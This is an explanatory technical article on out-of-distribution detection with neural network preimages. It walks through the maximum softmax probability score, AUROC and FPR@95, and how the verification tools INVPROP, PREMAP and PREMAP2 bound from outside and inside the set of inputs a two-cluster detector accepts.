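# Out-of-distribution detection with neural network preimages

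## What it means to check an input against a preimage

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that did not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. A detector either accepts an input as familiar or flags it. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that a function maps into that set. If certain outputs of a neural network mean that an input looks familiar, their preimage contains exactly the inputs that the network accepts, so preimages offer a way to study the detector as a whole.

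Researchers in neural network verification, which proves mathematical statements about trained networks, have built tools that approximate a preimage with a set that either contains it or lies inside it. There is little direct evidence that this helps with OOD detection. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) tried it on a synthetic problem with two-dimensional inputs in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, and Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) used a different tool on the same problem in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*.

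### Why a classifier labels inputs it has never met

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an input can be unfamiliar. Under a covariate shift, the input looks different but the correct label stays the same, as when a cartoon replaces a photograph or typed characters replace handwritten ones. Under a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was missing from the training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs, for example, has no correct label for an airplane.

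An input can be rare and still be in-distribution. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) gives the example of a distribution of cats. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an unusual draw from that distribution, while a dog comes from a different one.

The classifier labels the airplane anyway because of how its last step works. The network's raw outputs are logits, one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the logits $y_1, \dots, y_K$ into probabilities:

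$$p_k = \frac{e^{y_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{y_j}}$$

These probabilities sum to 1 over the classes in the training data, so the airplane's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" must add up to 1. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of −8 and −10. If the airplane lowers both logits by ten, the probabilities stay the same.

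*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) connects the problem to the closed-set assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Under that assumption, a cat-and-dog classifier is trained only to tell cats from dogs. Li and colleagues point out that an airplane may well have some feature that separates the two, and then the classifier will label it with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave its predicted class an average probability of 91% even when the input was random Gaussian noise.

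### Scores and thresholds

Hendrycks and Gimpel nevertheless proposed using that same probability to detect OOD inputs. Their score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the $p_k$. In the notation of *Igeood* (2022), the detector flags an input $x$ as OOD when its score $s(x)$ is at most a threshold $\delta$, and accepts it otherwise. Detectors that threshold a score computed from the classifier's outputs are called confidence-based detectors.

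Ranking inputs by confidence works better than the 91% suggests, because real digits tend to score even higher. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for digits against Gaussian noise. The ranking is therefore fairly good, even though a confidence of 91% is a poor guide to whether an input is a digit at all.

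A working detector needs a threshold, which AUROC does not set. FPR@95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it this way, with familiar inputs as the positive class. *What Information Matters?* (2026) instead describes it as the rate at which familiar inputs are flagged, so anyone comparing numbers across papers should check which definition each one uses.

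*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives an idea of typical values. Over five sets of unfamiliar images, MSP averaged an AUROC of 0.816 and an FPR@95 of 57%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP also accepted more than half of the unfamiliar ones.

The averages hide large differences between test sets. ViM, another detector in the same comparison, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on images of textures but only 0.66 on a set called SSB-hard. Both measures depend on which unfamiliar images the testers chose, and neither shows how well a detector would do on others.

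### The set of everything a detector accepts

Preimages come in at this point. Take a network $f$, a domain $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs, and an acceptance region $A$, which is the set of outputs that the designer counts as a sign of familiar data. The preimage of $A$ is

$$f^{-1}(A) = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in A\}.$$

Another name for it is the accepted set, since it consists of every input that the detector lets through. (Usage varies a little. In *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (2015), "acceptance region" means this set of inputs, and not a set of outputs.)

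The domain is normally a box that sets a minimum and maximum value for each input coordinate, such as black and white for a pixel. Without such limits, the accepted set could have infinite volume, which would make volume comparisons meaningless. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the definition with a parking task. The input is a position in a square with sides of length 2. Each quarter of the square is a parking lot, and a small network is trained to predict which lot contains the position. Let $A$ be the set of outputs in which lot 1 has the highest score. Its preimage is the part of the square that the network labels as lot 1, which may differ from the real lot.

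By definition, an input in the domain lies in the exact preimage if and only if the network's output for it lies in the acceptance region. For example, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, threshold a network's single output at 0.5 to get a result of 1 or 0, and define the preimage as all inputs in the domain with result 1. Running the network once and comparing its output with 0.5 is therefore enough to determine whether an input belongs to that set.

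Checking a single input against the exact preimage is equivalent to running the network on it and applying a threshold. Computing and storing the whole preimage, then looking inputs up in it, would give the same results but use far more computing resources.

A computed preimage can be used to answer questions about all inputs at once, such as whether the detector accepts anything in a corner of the domain that holds no training data, or what fraction of the domain it accepts. Testing can show that the detector accepts some input in that corner by finding an example, but no finite number of rejected test inputs can establish that it accepts none. When introducing their tool, INVPROP, Kotha and colleagues point out that researchers mostly evaluate OOD detectors on known OOD data, which gives no guarantee about the rest of the input space.

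This check works with any kind of score. *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term level set estimation for splitting the input space at a score threshold. For MSP, the function is the classifier followed by softmax and a maximum, and the acceptance region is every value above $\delta$. The function can also be a probability density, as when Ruff and colleagues define normal inputs as those with density above a threshold. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes choosing that threshold so that the accepted set holds, for example, 95% of the probability mass. Each of these detectors has an accepted set, and they differ in the function and region the designer picked. Preimages are therefore a way to examine an existing score, rather than another score competing with MSP.

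In practice, the choice of acceptance region affects how easy the examination is. Preimage tools usually require a region defined by linear inequalities on the logits. Conditions on softmax probabilities don't come in that form, but some are easy to convert. With two classes, for example, an MSP of at least 0.9 is equivalent to a gap of at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ between the two logits.

### Bounding the set from outside and inside

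The exact preimage can be computed in principle. The networks mostly use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix which neurons are on (passing their input through) and which are off (outputting zero), the whole network is a linear function. A linear inequality, such as $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 3$, defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A bounded region formed by intersecting finitely many half-spaces is a polytope. If the acceptance region has flat sides and the domain is a box, the exact preimage is a collection of polytopes, each corresponding to one pattern of on and off neurons.

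The number of patterns is a problem because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Their parking network is an easy case because its inputs are two-dimensional. Ten straight lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces, so the network's two hidden layers of 10 neurons can produce at most 56 × 56 = 3,136 pieces. Images have many more dimensions, so they don't keep the count low in this way.

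The exact problem is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the assignments that make a logical formula true. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Marzari and colleagues and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) both cite this hardness as the reason to use approximations.

A preimage can be approximated by a simpler set that provably contains all of it (an over-approximation) or provably lies inside it (an under-approximation). The network rejects every input outside an over-approximation and accepts every input inside an under-approximation.

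Björklund and colleagues obtain both approximations from linear bounds. Suppose the detector accepts $x$ when its score $g(x) \ge 0$, and a tool has found linear functions $L$ and $U$ with $L(x) \le g(x) \le U(x)$ everywhere in the domain. The detector must then accept wherever $L(x) \ge 0$ and reject wherever $U(x) < 0$. The inputs with $L(x) \ge 0$ therefore form an under-approximation of the preimage, and those with $U(x) \ge 0$ form an over-approximation.

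The standard measure of an approximation's quality is the approximation ratio, which is the volume of the approximating set divided by the volume of the true preimage. The ratio is at least 1 for an over-approximation and at most 1 for an under-approximation.

### A one-dimensional illustration

As an invented example, let the input be a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, and let the score be $1 - |x|$. This is a tiny ReLU network, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. The detector accepts when the score is 0.5 or more, so its exact preimage is the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. Suppose a tool returns [−0.6, 0.6] as an over-approximation and [−0.4, 0.4] as an under-approximation.

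| Input | Score | Verdict from running the network | What the two intervals prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | accept | certainly accepted |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | accept | nothing |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | reject | nothing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | reject | certainly rejected |

The preimage has length 1, so the approximation ratios are 1.2 ÷ 1 = 1.2 and 0.8 ÷ 1 = 0.8.

In the terms of Björklund and colleagues, 0.8 is a certified outlier, 0.3 is a certified non-outlier, and both inputs in the middle are "probable non-outliers". The last term is a little misleading for 0.55, which the network rejects. Running the network shows whether it rejects any single input, so the gap between the intervals matters mainly for claims about whole regions. These two intervals are enough to prove that the detector rejects everything above 0.6, but not that it rejects everything above 0.5.

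The same example shows why tools split the domain into pieces. On the whole interval from −1 to 1, the quantity to bound is $g(x) = 0.5 - |x|$, which equals −0.5 at both ends. A straight line that stays below $g$ must therefore be at or below −0.5 across the whole interval, so it certifies no input as accepted. Splitting the domain at zero makes $g$ a straight line on each half, so the bounds are exact and the two halves together give [−0.5, 0.5]. An over-approximation needs no splitting here, because the lines $0.5 - x$ and $0.5 + x$ both stay above $g$ and together rule out every input outside [−0.5, 0.5]. This fits with the experiments of Björklund and colleagues, who report that under-approximations were often harder to compute than over-approximations.

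The containment is proved, but the ratio is usually an estimate, because it requires the volume of the exact preimage, which is too hard to compute. Tools estimate that volume by sampling random inputs from the domain and counting how many the network accepts. The meaning of the ratio also depends on the number of dimensions. A box that is 20% too long on every side has a ratio of 1.2 in one dimension, 1.44 in two, and about 80 million in a hundred.

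### Describing the network and describing the data

Preimage tools address whether a computed set describes the network correctly, but not whether the network describes the data correctly. Suppose the familiar inputs in the illustration actually cluster around 0.9. Every interval and proof above is still correct, yet the detector rejects nearly all the familiar data. A "certified outlier" is therefore an input that the network provably rejects, and it may still come from the same source as the familiar data.

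*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof about a network computed in exact arithmetic does not automatically hold for the same network running in floating-point arithmetic on real hardware.

The second question is harder, partly because whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on where it came from, and the detector has access only to the input. If the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, no accepted set separates them perfectly. The network must also have learned the right distinctions. Li and colleagues argue that training a classifier only on trucks and cars does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If it confidently labels some dogs as trucks, those dogs belong to its accepted set, and an exact computation of the preimage would correctly include them.

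## A two-cluster detector bounded from outside

Most neural network verifiers start from a set of inputs, such as a photograph and every slightly altered version of it, and bound the outputs that the network can produce. INVPROP, which Kotha and colleagues built, instead starts from a set of outputs that the user picks and computes an over-approximation of that set's preimage. They tried it on a robot controller, where the chosen outputs were collisions, and on a small OOD detector, to check whether the detector accepts points far from its training data.

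### The detector and its outlier class

The detector's inputs are points in a square from −2 to 2 on both axes. Björklund and colleagues, who reused the same network, describe the familiar data as samples from two normal distributions some distance apart. The network has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons and three logits. The logits $y_0$ and $y_1$ correspond to the familiar classes, and $y_2$ corresponds to an added outlier class for unfamiliar inputs.

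The outlier class needs training examples too. Kotha and colleagues drew points uniformly from the square, discarded any too close to the familiar data, and labelled the rest as outliers. This technique, called outlier exposure, is easy in a two-dimensional square because random points can cover nearly all of the space.

With the third logit, the classifier no longer has to divide all its probability between the familiar classes, as the cat-and-dog classifier did with the airplane. It can give most of the probability to the outlier class instead. The detector's score is the logit gap,

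$$\max(y_0, y_1) - y_2,$$

and it accepts an input when the gap is at least zero. Logits of 3, −1 and 1 give a gap of 2, so the detector accepts. Logits of 0.5, −1 and 1 give a gap of −0.5, so it flags the input.

Kotha and colleagues plotted the trained detector's confidence over the square and found that it rises towards the centres of the clusters, as it should. But a plot like this shows the confidence only at a dense set of test points, and nobody can draw one for an input with hundreds of dimensions.

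### Writing the maximum as a ReLU layer

INVPROP requires an acceptance region defined by linear inequalities that all hold at once. The detector accepts an input if either $y_0$ or $y_1$ is at least $y_2$, and no such set of inequalities can describe that region. Linear inequalities that hold at two points also hold at their midpoint, but the logits (2, −2, 1) and (−2, 2, 1) both pass while their midpoint, (0, 0, 1), fails.

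The solution is to move the maximum into the network, using the identity

$$\max(y_0, y_1) = \max(y_0 - y_1,\, 0) + y_1.$$

The first term on the right is a ReLU, so one extra layer can compute it. That layer must also pass $y_1$ and $y_2$ through unchanged, but a ReLU would turn their negative values into zero. Kotha and colleagues therefore subtract a known lower bound $M$ on the logit, apply the ReLU, and add $M$ back. If $M$ is −10 and $y_1$ is −4, subtracting $M$ gives 6, which the ReLU doesn't change, and adding $M$ back gives −4.

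The version with $M$ adds no approximation error, because a neuron that is always on is a linear function. The alternative $y_1 = \max(y_1, 0) - \max(-y_1, 0)$ needs no $M$, but both of its ReLUs may switch on and off across the domain, and INVPROP can only approximate a neuron that does that.

The extra layer has three neurons, one for $y_0 - y_1$ and one for each of the two logits it carries through. These feed two outputs, the larger familiar logit and the outlier logit, so the acceptance region is now a single inequality between them. The added layer is why Kotha and colleagues give the layer sizes as 200, 200, 3 and 2, while Björklund and colleagues give them as 200, 200 and 3.

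Another option is to split the region by the winning class. The detector accepts an input when either $y_0$ or $y_1$ is the largest logit, and each condition is a pair of linear inequalities. A tool could bound the two preimages separately and take their union. Kotha and colleagues had not implemented branching on outputs at the time.

### A gap of zero or 90% confidence

The paper is not quite consistent about where the detector's boundary lies. The main text uses a gap of zero, while an appendix refers to inputs that the network accepts with 90% confidence. The most natural reading of the appendix is that the two familiar classes together receive a probability of at least 0.9. They must then have at least nine times the probability of the outlier class, which means

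$$\ln\left(e^{y_0} + e^{y_1}\right) - y_2 \;\ge\; \ln 9 \approx 2.20.$$

The first term, log-sum-exp, is a smoothed maximum that exceeds the larger logit by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Confidence is therefore at least 90% when the logit gap is 2.20 or more, and below 90% when the gap is less than about 1.50. At a gap of zero, the familiar classes hold between a half and two thirds of the probability.

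The 90% rule is therefore much stricter than the zero-gap rule, and every input that passes it also passes the zero-gap rule. An over-approximation computed for a gap of zero is still valid for the 90% rule, but its approximation ratio would be worse because the true preimage is smaller. The results section gives the condition as $\max(y_0, y_1) > y_2$, and Björklund and colleagues also describe comparing the logits directly, so the published numbers probably use a gap of zero.

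### Building a bounding set out of half-planes

Minimizing $c \cdot x$ over all accepted inputs $x$, for a chosen direction $c$, bounds the accepted set on one side. If the minimum is $b$, every accepted input lies in the half-plane $c \cdot x \ge b$. For example, if $c = (1, 0)$, then $b$ is the smallest first coordinate of any accepted point, and the half-plane is everything on or to the right of a vertical line.

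Repeating this for many directions and keeping only the points in every half-plane gives a convex polygon around the accepted set. Using all possible directions would give the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the accepted set. Kotha and colleagues used 40 directions, spaced 9° apart.

A number lower than the true minimum still gives a valid half-plane, but a looser one. INVPROP can therefore replace a hard minimisation with an easier problem whose answer never exceeds the true minimum, and the polygon will still contain every accepted input.

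The exact minimisation is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron gets a variable $z$ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints reproduce the network's arithmetic and require the output to be in the acceptance region. The detector has 400 hidden neurons plus the one for $y_0 - y_1$, so there may be up to 401 on-off choices. As Kotha and colleagues note, this problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

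The first simplification is to let $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Suppose a neuron's input $v$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The exact ReLU output is $\max(0, v)$. The relaxed program allows any output $w$ with

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w \le \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a graph of $w$ against $v$, these three lines form a triangle whose two lower sides are the true ReLU. If $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 1 for an input of 0, although the real neuron outputs 0. The triangle shrinks as the limits narrow, and it disappears if $l$ is zero or more, because the neuron is always on.

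The relaxed program is much easier to solve than the exact one, but tightening the limits $l$ and $u$ would require solving two such programs for every hidden neuron, several times over. Kotha and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation, so they simplified again.

### What alpha and gamma do

Write the output constraint as $h(x) \le 0$. For the detector, $h(x) = y_2 - \max(y_0, y_1)$. For any number $\gamma \ge 0$, the smallest value of $c \cdot x$ over accepted inputs is at least

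$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \big[\, c \cdot x + \gamma\, h(x) \,\big].$$

This holds because $h(x)$ is zero or negative at every accepted input, so the added term cannot raise the value there. The minimum now runs over the whole domain, and the output constraint has become a penalty of size $\gamma$ on rejected inputs. This construction is called a Lagrangian dual. If there are several output constraints, each has its own $\gamma$.

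The problem is now also an ordinary forward verification problem. The expression in brackets is the output of a slightly larger network, with an extra connection that carries the input directly to the output. Existing bound propagation methods can push linear bounds through this network layer by layer, which takes little more than matrix multiplication on a graphics card. Setting $\gamma$ to zero removes the output constraint and recovers the standard method.

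The other variable, $\alpha$, is the slope of the straight line $w = \alpha v$ that bound propagation uses below each ReLU, on the lower side of the triangle. Any slope between 0 and 1 works, and each neuron that can be on or off gets its own $\alpha$. Every allowed choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ gives a valid bound, so INVPROP can search for a good choice by gradient ascent and stop at any time.

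A toy network from the paper shows what the two variables do. It has one input $x$ between −2 and 2, and its output is

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x + 1).$$

Suppose we want an upper bound on $x$ for inputs whose output is between 1 and 1.02. INVPROP starts its search with every $\alpha$ at 0.5. The line below the network's output is then $0.5x + 0.5(x+1) = x + 0.5$, and even the best $\gamma$ gives only $x \le 0.52$. If both $\alpha$ values rise to 1, the line becomes $2x + 1$. The bound is still the useless $x \le 2$ with $\gamma = 0$, but it tightens to $x \le 1.005$ with $\gamma = 0.25$ and to the exact bound, $x \le 0.01$, with $\gamma = 0.5$.

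### Why the hidden bounds need several passes

Kotha and colleagues use the toy network to make a different point, about the limits $l$ and $u$ on its first hidden neuron. That neuron's value before the ReLU is $x$.

A standard verifier uses only the constraints that come before a neuron. Here that means the input domain, which gives the range [−2, 2]. Suppose we instead use only the constraints that come after the neuron. Both ReLU terms are at least zero and add up to at most 1.02, so the first term is at most 1.02. That gives $x \le 1.02$ but no lower limit, since a ReLU turns every negative input into zero.

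Using everything together gives a far narrower range. If $x$ were negative, the first term would be 0 and the second would be less than 1, so the output could not reach 1. Therefore $x \ge 0$ and the output is $2x + 1$. Since $2x + 1 \le 1.02$, $x$ is at most 0.01, and the true range is [0, 0.01]. Intersecting the two partial answers gives [−2, 1.02], which is about 300 times as wide.

People can find this range with a short argument by cases, but INVPROP has to reach it through triangles, and the triangles themselves depend on the ranges. On the first pass, with $x$ in [−2, 2], the upper sides of the two triangles are $0.5x + 1$ and $0.75x + 1.5$. Their sum must be at least 1, which only proves that $x \ge -1.2$. The new range makes both triangles smaller, so repeating the same calculation gives a better answer. Working it through by hand, with the best $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ each time, gives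 these ranges:

| Pass | Proven range for $x$ |
|---|---|
| Start | [−2, 2] |
| 1 | [−1.2, 0.01] |
| 2 | [−0.014, 0.01] |
| 3 | [−0.0041, 0.01] |
| 4 | [−0.0017, 0.01] |

Forward verification normally makes one sweep from the first layer to the last, because each neuron's range depends only on the layers before it. With an output constraint, every range also depends on later layers. INVPROP therefore starts with forward bounds that are quick to compute, then works back from the last hidden layer to the input, and repeats. Each upper and lower bound has its own $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ values. INVPROP updates the half-planes last in each round and stops when they no longer improve. All 40 half-planes share the same hidden bounds, so the compute-intensive part does not have to start again for each direction.

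The robot experiment shows how much this can matter in a deeper network. Kotha and colleagues chained copies of the robot's controller into a 21-layer network to find every starting position from which the robot would hit an obstacle ten steps later. Over repeated passes, the approximation ratio improved by about four orders of magnitude. INVPROP reached a ratio of 1.46 after 17.9 seconds, while an earlier tool, ReBreach-LP, had a ratio of about 4,021 after 42.9 seconds. This experiment is stronger evidence for INVPROP as a bounding tool than anything in the OOD experiment, because it includes a competing method on an established benchmark.

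The repeated passes also take the most computation. According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, optimising all the hidden bounds takes too much computation to be practical, since a network may have thousands of hidden neurons for each output. In their example, recomputing the bounds for a single piece of the domain can take 10 seconds in a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Their faster method uses known linear constraints to shrink the input box and then updates the stored bounds over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds. In the toy network, the line $2x + 1$ and the limit of 1.02 would immediately cut the box down to $x \le 0.01$.

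### Splitting the square

The bound is still loose because the triangles allow outputs that the network's neurons cannot produce, and because a single polygon has to be convex even if the accepted set is not. INVPROP reduces both problems by cutting the domain into smaller boxes, bounding the accepted inputs in each box, and taking the union of the results.

Smaller boxes help with the triangles because each hidden neuron has a narrower range, and some neurons are then always on or always off. They help with the shape because a union of convex polygons doesn't have to be convex. A cut between the two clusters, for example, would give each cluster its own polygon.

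Kotha and colleagues compared the exact solver with INVPROP, using 40 half-planes for each. They estimated the areas from a million evenly distributed points. If the approximation ratio is $r$, the network rejects a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of the bounding set.

| Method | Approximation ratio | Share of the bounding set that the network rejects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, no splitting | 1.47 | 32% | 1,562 s |
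| INVPROP, no splitting | 4.39 | 77% | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, four input branches | 1.14 | 12% | 12.0 s |

The exact solver took 26 minutes, and the network still rejects almost a third of the area of its polygon. More directions would hardly help. Forty evenly spaced half-planes around a disc enclose only about 0.2% more area than the disc, so the ratio of 1.47 must be close to that of the convex hull.

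The hull fits badly because a convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If it covers both clusters, it also covers the strip between them, where the detector was trained to reject. If the accepted set were two discs of radius $r$ with centres a distance $d$ apart, the hull's ratio would be $0.5 + d/(\pi r)$, which is about 1.46 when $d = 3r$ and 3.7 when $d = 10r$. No single convex set covering both discs could have a lower ratio, however long the computation ran.

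Without splitting, INVPROP was about 400 times faster than the exact solver, but its polygon had three times the area. The relaxations caused that threefold increase, on top of the factor of 1.47 from convexity. With four branches, INVPROP was faster than the exact solver and gave a tighter bound, but the exact solver ran without branching. Given the same four boxes, the exact solver would have produced a bound at least as tight as INVPROP's, though it would probably have taken much longer.

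A ratio's usefulness depends on how much of the square the detector accepts. If it accepted 10%, the bound with a ratio of 4.39 would cover 44% of the square and prove that the detector rejects the other 56%. The bound with a ratio of 1.14 would prove rejection for 89%, out of a possible 90%.

### Using the half-planes as a run-time check

The result is a short list of directions $c_k$ and limits $b_k$ that a system could store. For each new input $x$, the system would compute $c_k \cdot x$ for each direction and compare the result with $b_k$. With four branches, it would first find the box that contains $x$ and then use that box's list.

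If $x$ violates even one inequality, it is a certified outlier, meaning its outlier logit is provably larger than both familiar logits. If $x$ satisfies every inequality, it is only a "probable non-outlier", because proving acceptance would require an under-approximation. The system would have to run the network to find out more. With the unsplit INVPROP polygon, the network rejects 77% of the area labelled "probable non-outlier".

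Checking an input against forty half-planes takes 80 multiplications, compared with about 41,000 for running the network. The check can never flag an input that the network would have accepted, so it makes detection faster but not more accurate. It could also expose an error in deployment, because if the running network accepts a point that the half-planes exclude, its weights or arithmetic differ from those of the network the engineers verified.

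The half-planes can also be used to show that the detector accepts nothing in a whole region. For a rectangle, one half-plane is enough if it applies throughout the rectangle and excludes all four corners. For a single rectangle chosen in advance, an ordinary forward verifier could prove the same thing by bounding the logit gap there. The preimage bound is useful when there are many suspicious regions or their locations aren't known in advance.

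These proofs hold only up to rounding error. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes this limit for state-of-the-art verifiers in general. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, add that an input very close to a decision boundary may fall on either side depending on how a computer runs the network. A designer could allow for errors in the network's outputs by bounding the inputs whose gap is at least, for example, −0.001 instead of 0. Rounding inside the verifier would still need separate treatment.

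### How far the experiment goes

The OOD experiment is a proof of concept on one small network and one synthetic dataset. Kotha and colleagues measured how tightly INVPROP encloses the accepted set and how long that takes. They did not report an AUROC or an FPR@95, or compare INVPROP with another detector such as MSP. The approximation ratio doesn't measure how far the accepted set extends from the clusters, which matters when the concern is distant inputs.

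Kotha and colleagues also built INVPROP into α,β-CROWN, a general verifier that won the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, the addition made most robustness proofs faster and completed some that had previously run out of time. However, those proofs cover small changes to a given image, not the full set of images that a detector accepts.

Kotha and colleagues expected the full set to be difficult for images. They warned that a few half-spaces may describe its shape poorly, and that splitting the input domain becomes less effective as the number of dimensions grows. Halving the range of every coordinate gives four boxes in the plane, but $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, for a 28 by 28 pixel image.

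Choosing the directions is another obstacle. In the plane, 40 directions leave gaps of only 9° between neighbours. For the small image, bounding each pixel above and below already takes 1,568 half-spaces, and the result is only a box. Kotha and colleagues add that directions are hard to sample evenly in such spaces, which would make it hard even to measure how well the method works.

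## The same detector bounded from both sides, and the cost for images

INVPROP's polygons can prove that the two-cluster detector rejects an input, but proving acceptance requires an under-approximation. INVPROP can produce one indirectly if the user over-approximates the inputs that fail the condition and keeps everything outside that set. Zhang and colleagues did this to compare INVPROP with their own tool, PREMAP, which computes both kinds of approximation directly. Björklund and colleagues later built a faster version, PREMAP2, and ran it on the two-cluster detector and on images of traffic signs.

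### Polytopes from linear bounds

As in the one-dimensional illustration, both tools use linear lower bounds to build an under-approximation and linear upper bounds to build an over-approximation. If several inequalities define the acceptance region, each has its own lower and upper bound, and each approximation is the polytope where all the corresponding bounds are at least zero.

On the parking network, the preimage of lot 1 is the square from 0 to 1 on both axes. Along the left edge of that square, the first lower bounds certify points up to a height of 0.63, and the first upper bounds rule out points above 1.18. The real boundary is at 1, and the bounds leave points between 0.63 and 1.18 undecided.

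The slope α of each ReLU's lower bound can still vary. PREMAP tunes these slopes to make an under-approximation as large as possible or an over-approximation as small as possible, whereas a robustness verifier tunes them for the worst input in a region. PREMAP estimates the polytope's volume by drawing random points and counting those inside. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient for gradient descent, so PREMAP replaces each in-or-out decision with a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 as a point crosses into the polytope.

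### Splitting on coordinates or on neurons

PREMAP splits the domain and takes the union of the results, as INVPROP does with its four branches. At each step, it splits the piece with the largest estimated gap between the approximation and the preimage.

Input splitting halves the range of one coordinate. PREMAP tries every coordinate and keeps the cut that helps most. ReLU splitting picks an unstable neuron, one that can be on or off within the piece, and separates the inputs that turn it on from those that turn it off. The neuron is then linear on each side, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation. The boundary between on and off can bend in the input space, so PREMAP uses a linear bound on the neuron as the cutting plane.

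Input splitting works better than ReLU splitting when there are few inputs, because a single split of the input space can determine whether several neurons are active. On a controller that balances a pole on a cart, which has four inputs, input splitting reached the target with 3 polytopes, while ReLU splitting needed 106. But for an image with 784 pixels, trying every coordinate would need too much memory, so Zhang and colleagues switched to ReLU splitting.

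If ReLU splitting continued until no unstable neurons remained, the polytopes would form the exact preimage. Runs on larger networks stop long before that, so the order of the splits matters a lot. PREMAP prefers neurons that divide the sample points evenly, which is a poor guide to how much the bounds will improve. PREMAP2 scores neurons mainly by how much looseness their triangles add to the final bound. When Björklund and colleagues switched off their improvements one at a time, the new scoring mattered most. PREMAP2 also uses each split to narrow the ranges of neurons in earlier layers, but this helped only slightly because the extra computation offset part of the gain.

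### What depends on the samples

PREMAP uses the random points to guide tuning and splitting, but the proof of containment does not depend on them. An unrepresentative sample can only lead to a poor split or an inaccurate estimate of the approximation ratio.

This also means a user can stop at any time and keep a valid answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that another split never shrinks the under-approximation, ignoring randomness in the slope tuning. In practice, the tools stop when the estimated ratio reaches a target, usually 0.9 for an under-approximation and 1.1 for an over-approximation.

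The estimate gets worse as the pieces get smaller. PREMAP draws all its points at the start, so after ten rounds of halving, each piece would contain about 10 of 10,000 points. PREMAP2 draws new points inside a piece when too few remain. It also resamples its points many times to get a confidence interval for each volume. With 2,000 points per piece, the 90% intervals were less than one percent wide on most of the image tasks.

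### Three verdicts on the two clusters

On the two-cluster detector, PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds to reach an under-approximation ratio of 0.9 and 2.9 seconds to reach an over-approximation ratio of 1.1, using only a CPU. INVPROP had taken longer on a graphics card to reach its best ratio of 1.14. This is one small problem, and the ranking can differ on others. On the parking task, Zhang and colleagues found that INVPROP's over-approximations were tighter and faster than those of the original PREMAP.

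With both approximations, every point in the square is a certified outlier, a certified non-outlier or undecided. The undecided points, also called "probable non-outliers", lie in the band between the two sets.

If the preimage has an area of 1, the undecided band has an area of 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, or 20% of the preimage's area. The network accepts half of that band and rejects the other half. For a detector that accepts 10% of the square, 89% would be certified outliers, 9% certified non-outliers and 2% undecided. The real band may be a little narrower, because PREMAP2 stops when it reaches its targets of 0.9 and 1.1.

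The designer could also use the under-approximation to prove that the detector accepts everything within some distance of a cluster's centre. If one of the certified polytopes lies in a part of the square with no familiar data, the detector wrongly accepts that whole region, and the designer can add outlier training examples there.

A certified outlier can still be familiar data. Some probably are in this experiment, because the familiar data come from normal distributions, which have no edge. About 1.1% of samples from a circular two-dimensional normal distribution fall more than three standard deviations from the centre. If the detector accepted exactly the points within three standard deviations of either centre, it would reject about that share of familiar points, and a tight enough over-approximation would certify them as outliers. An unfamiliar point in the middle of a cluster would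 likewise be a certified non-outlier.

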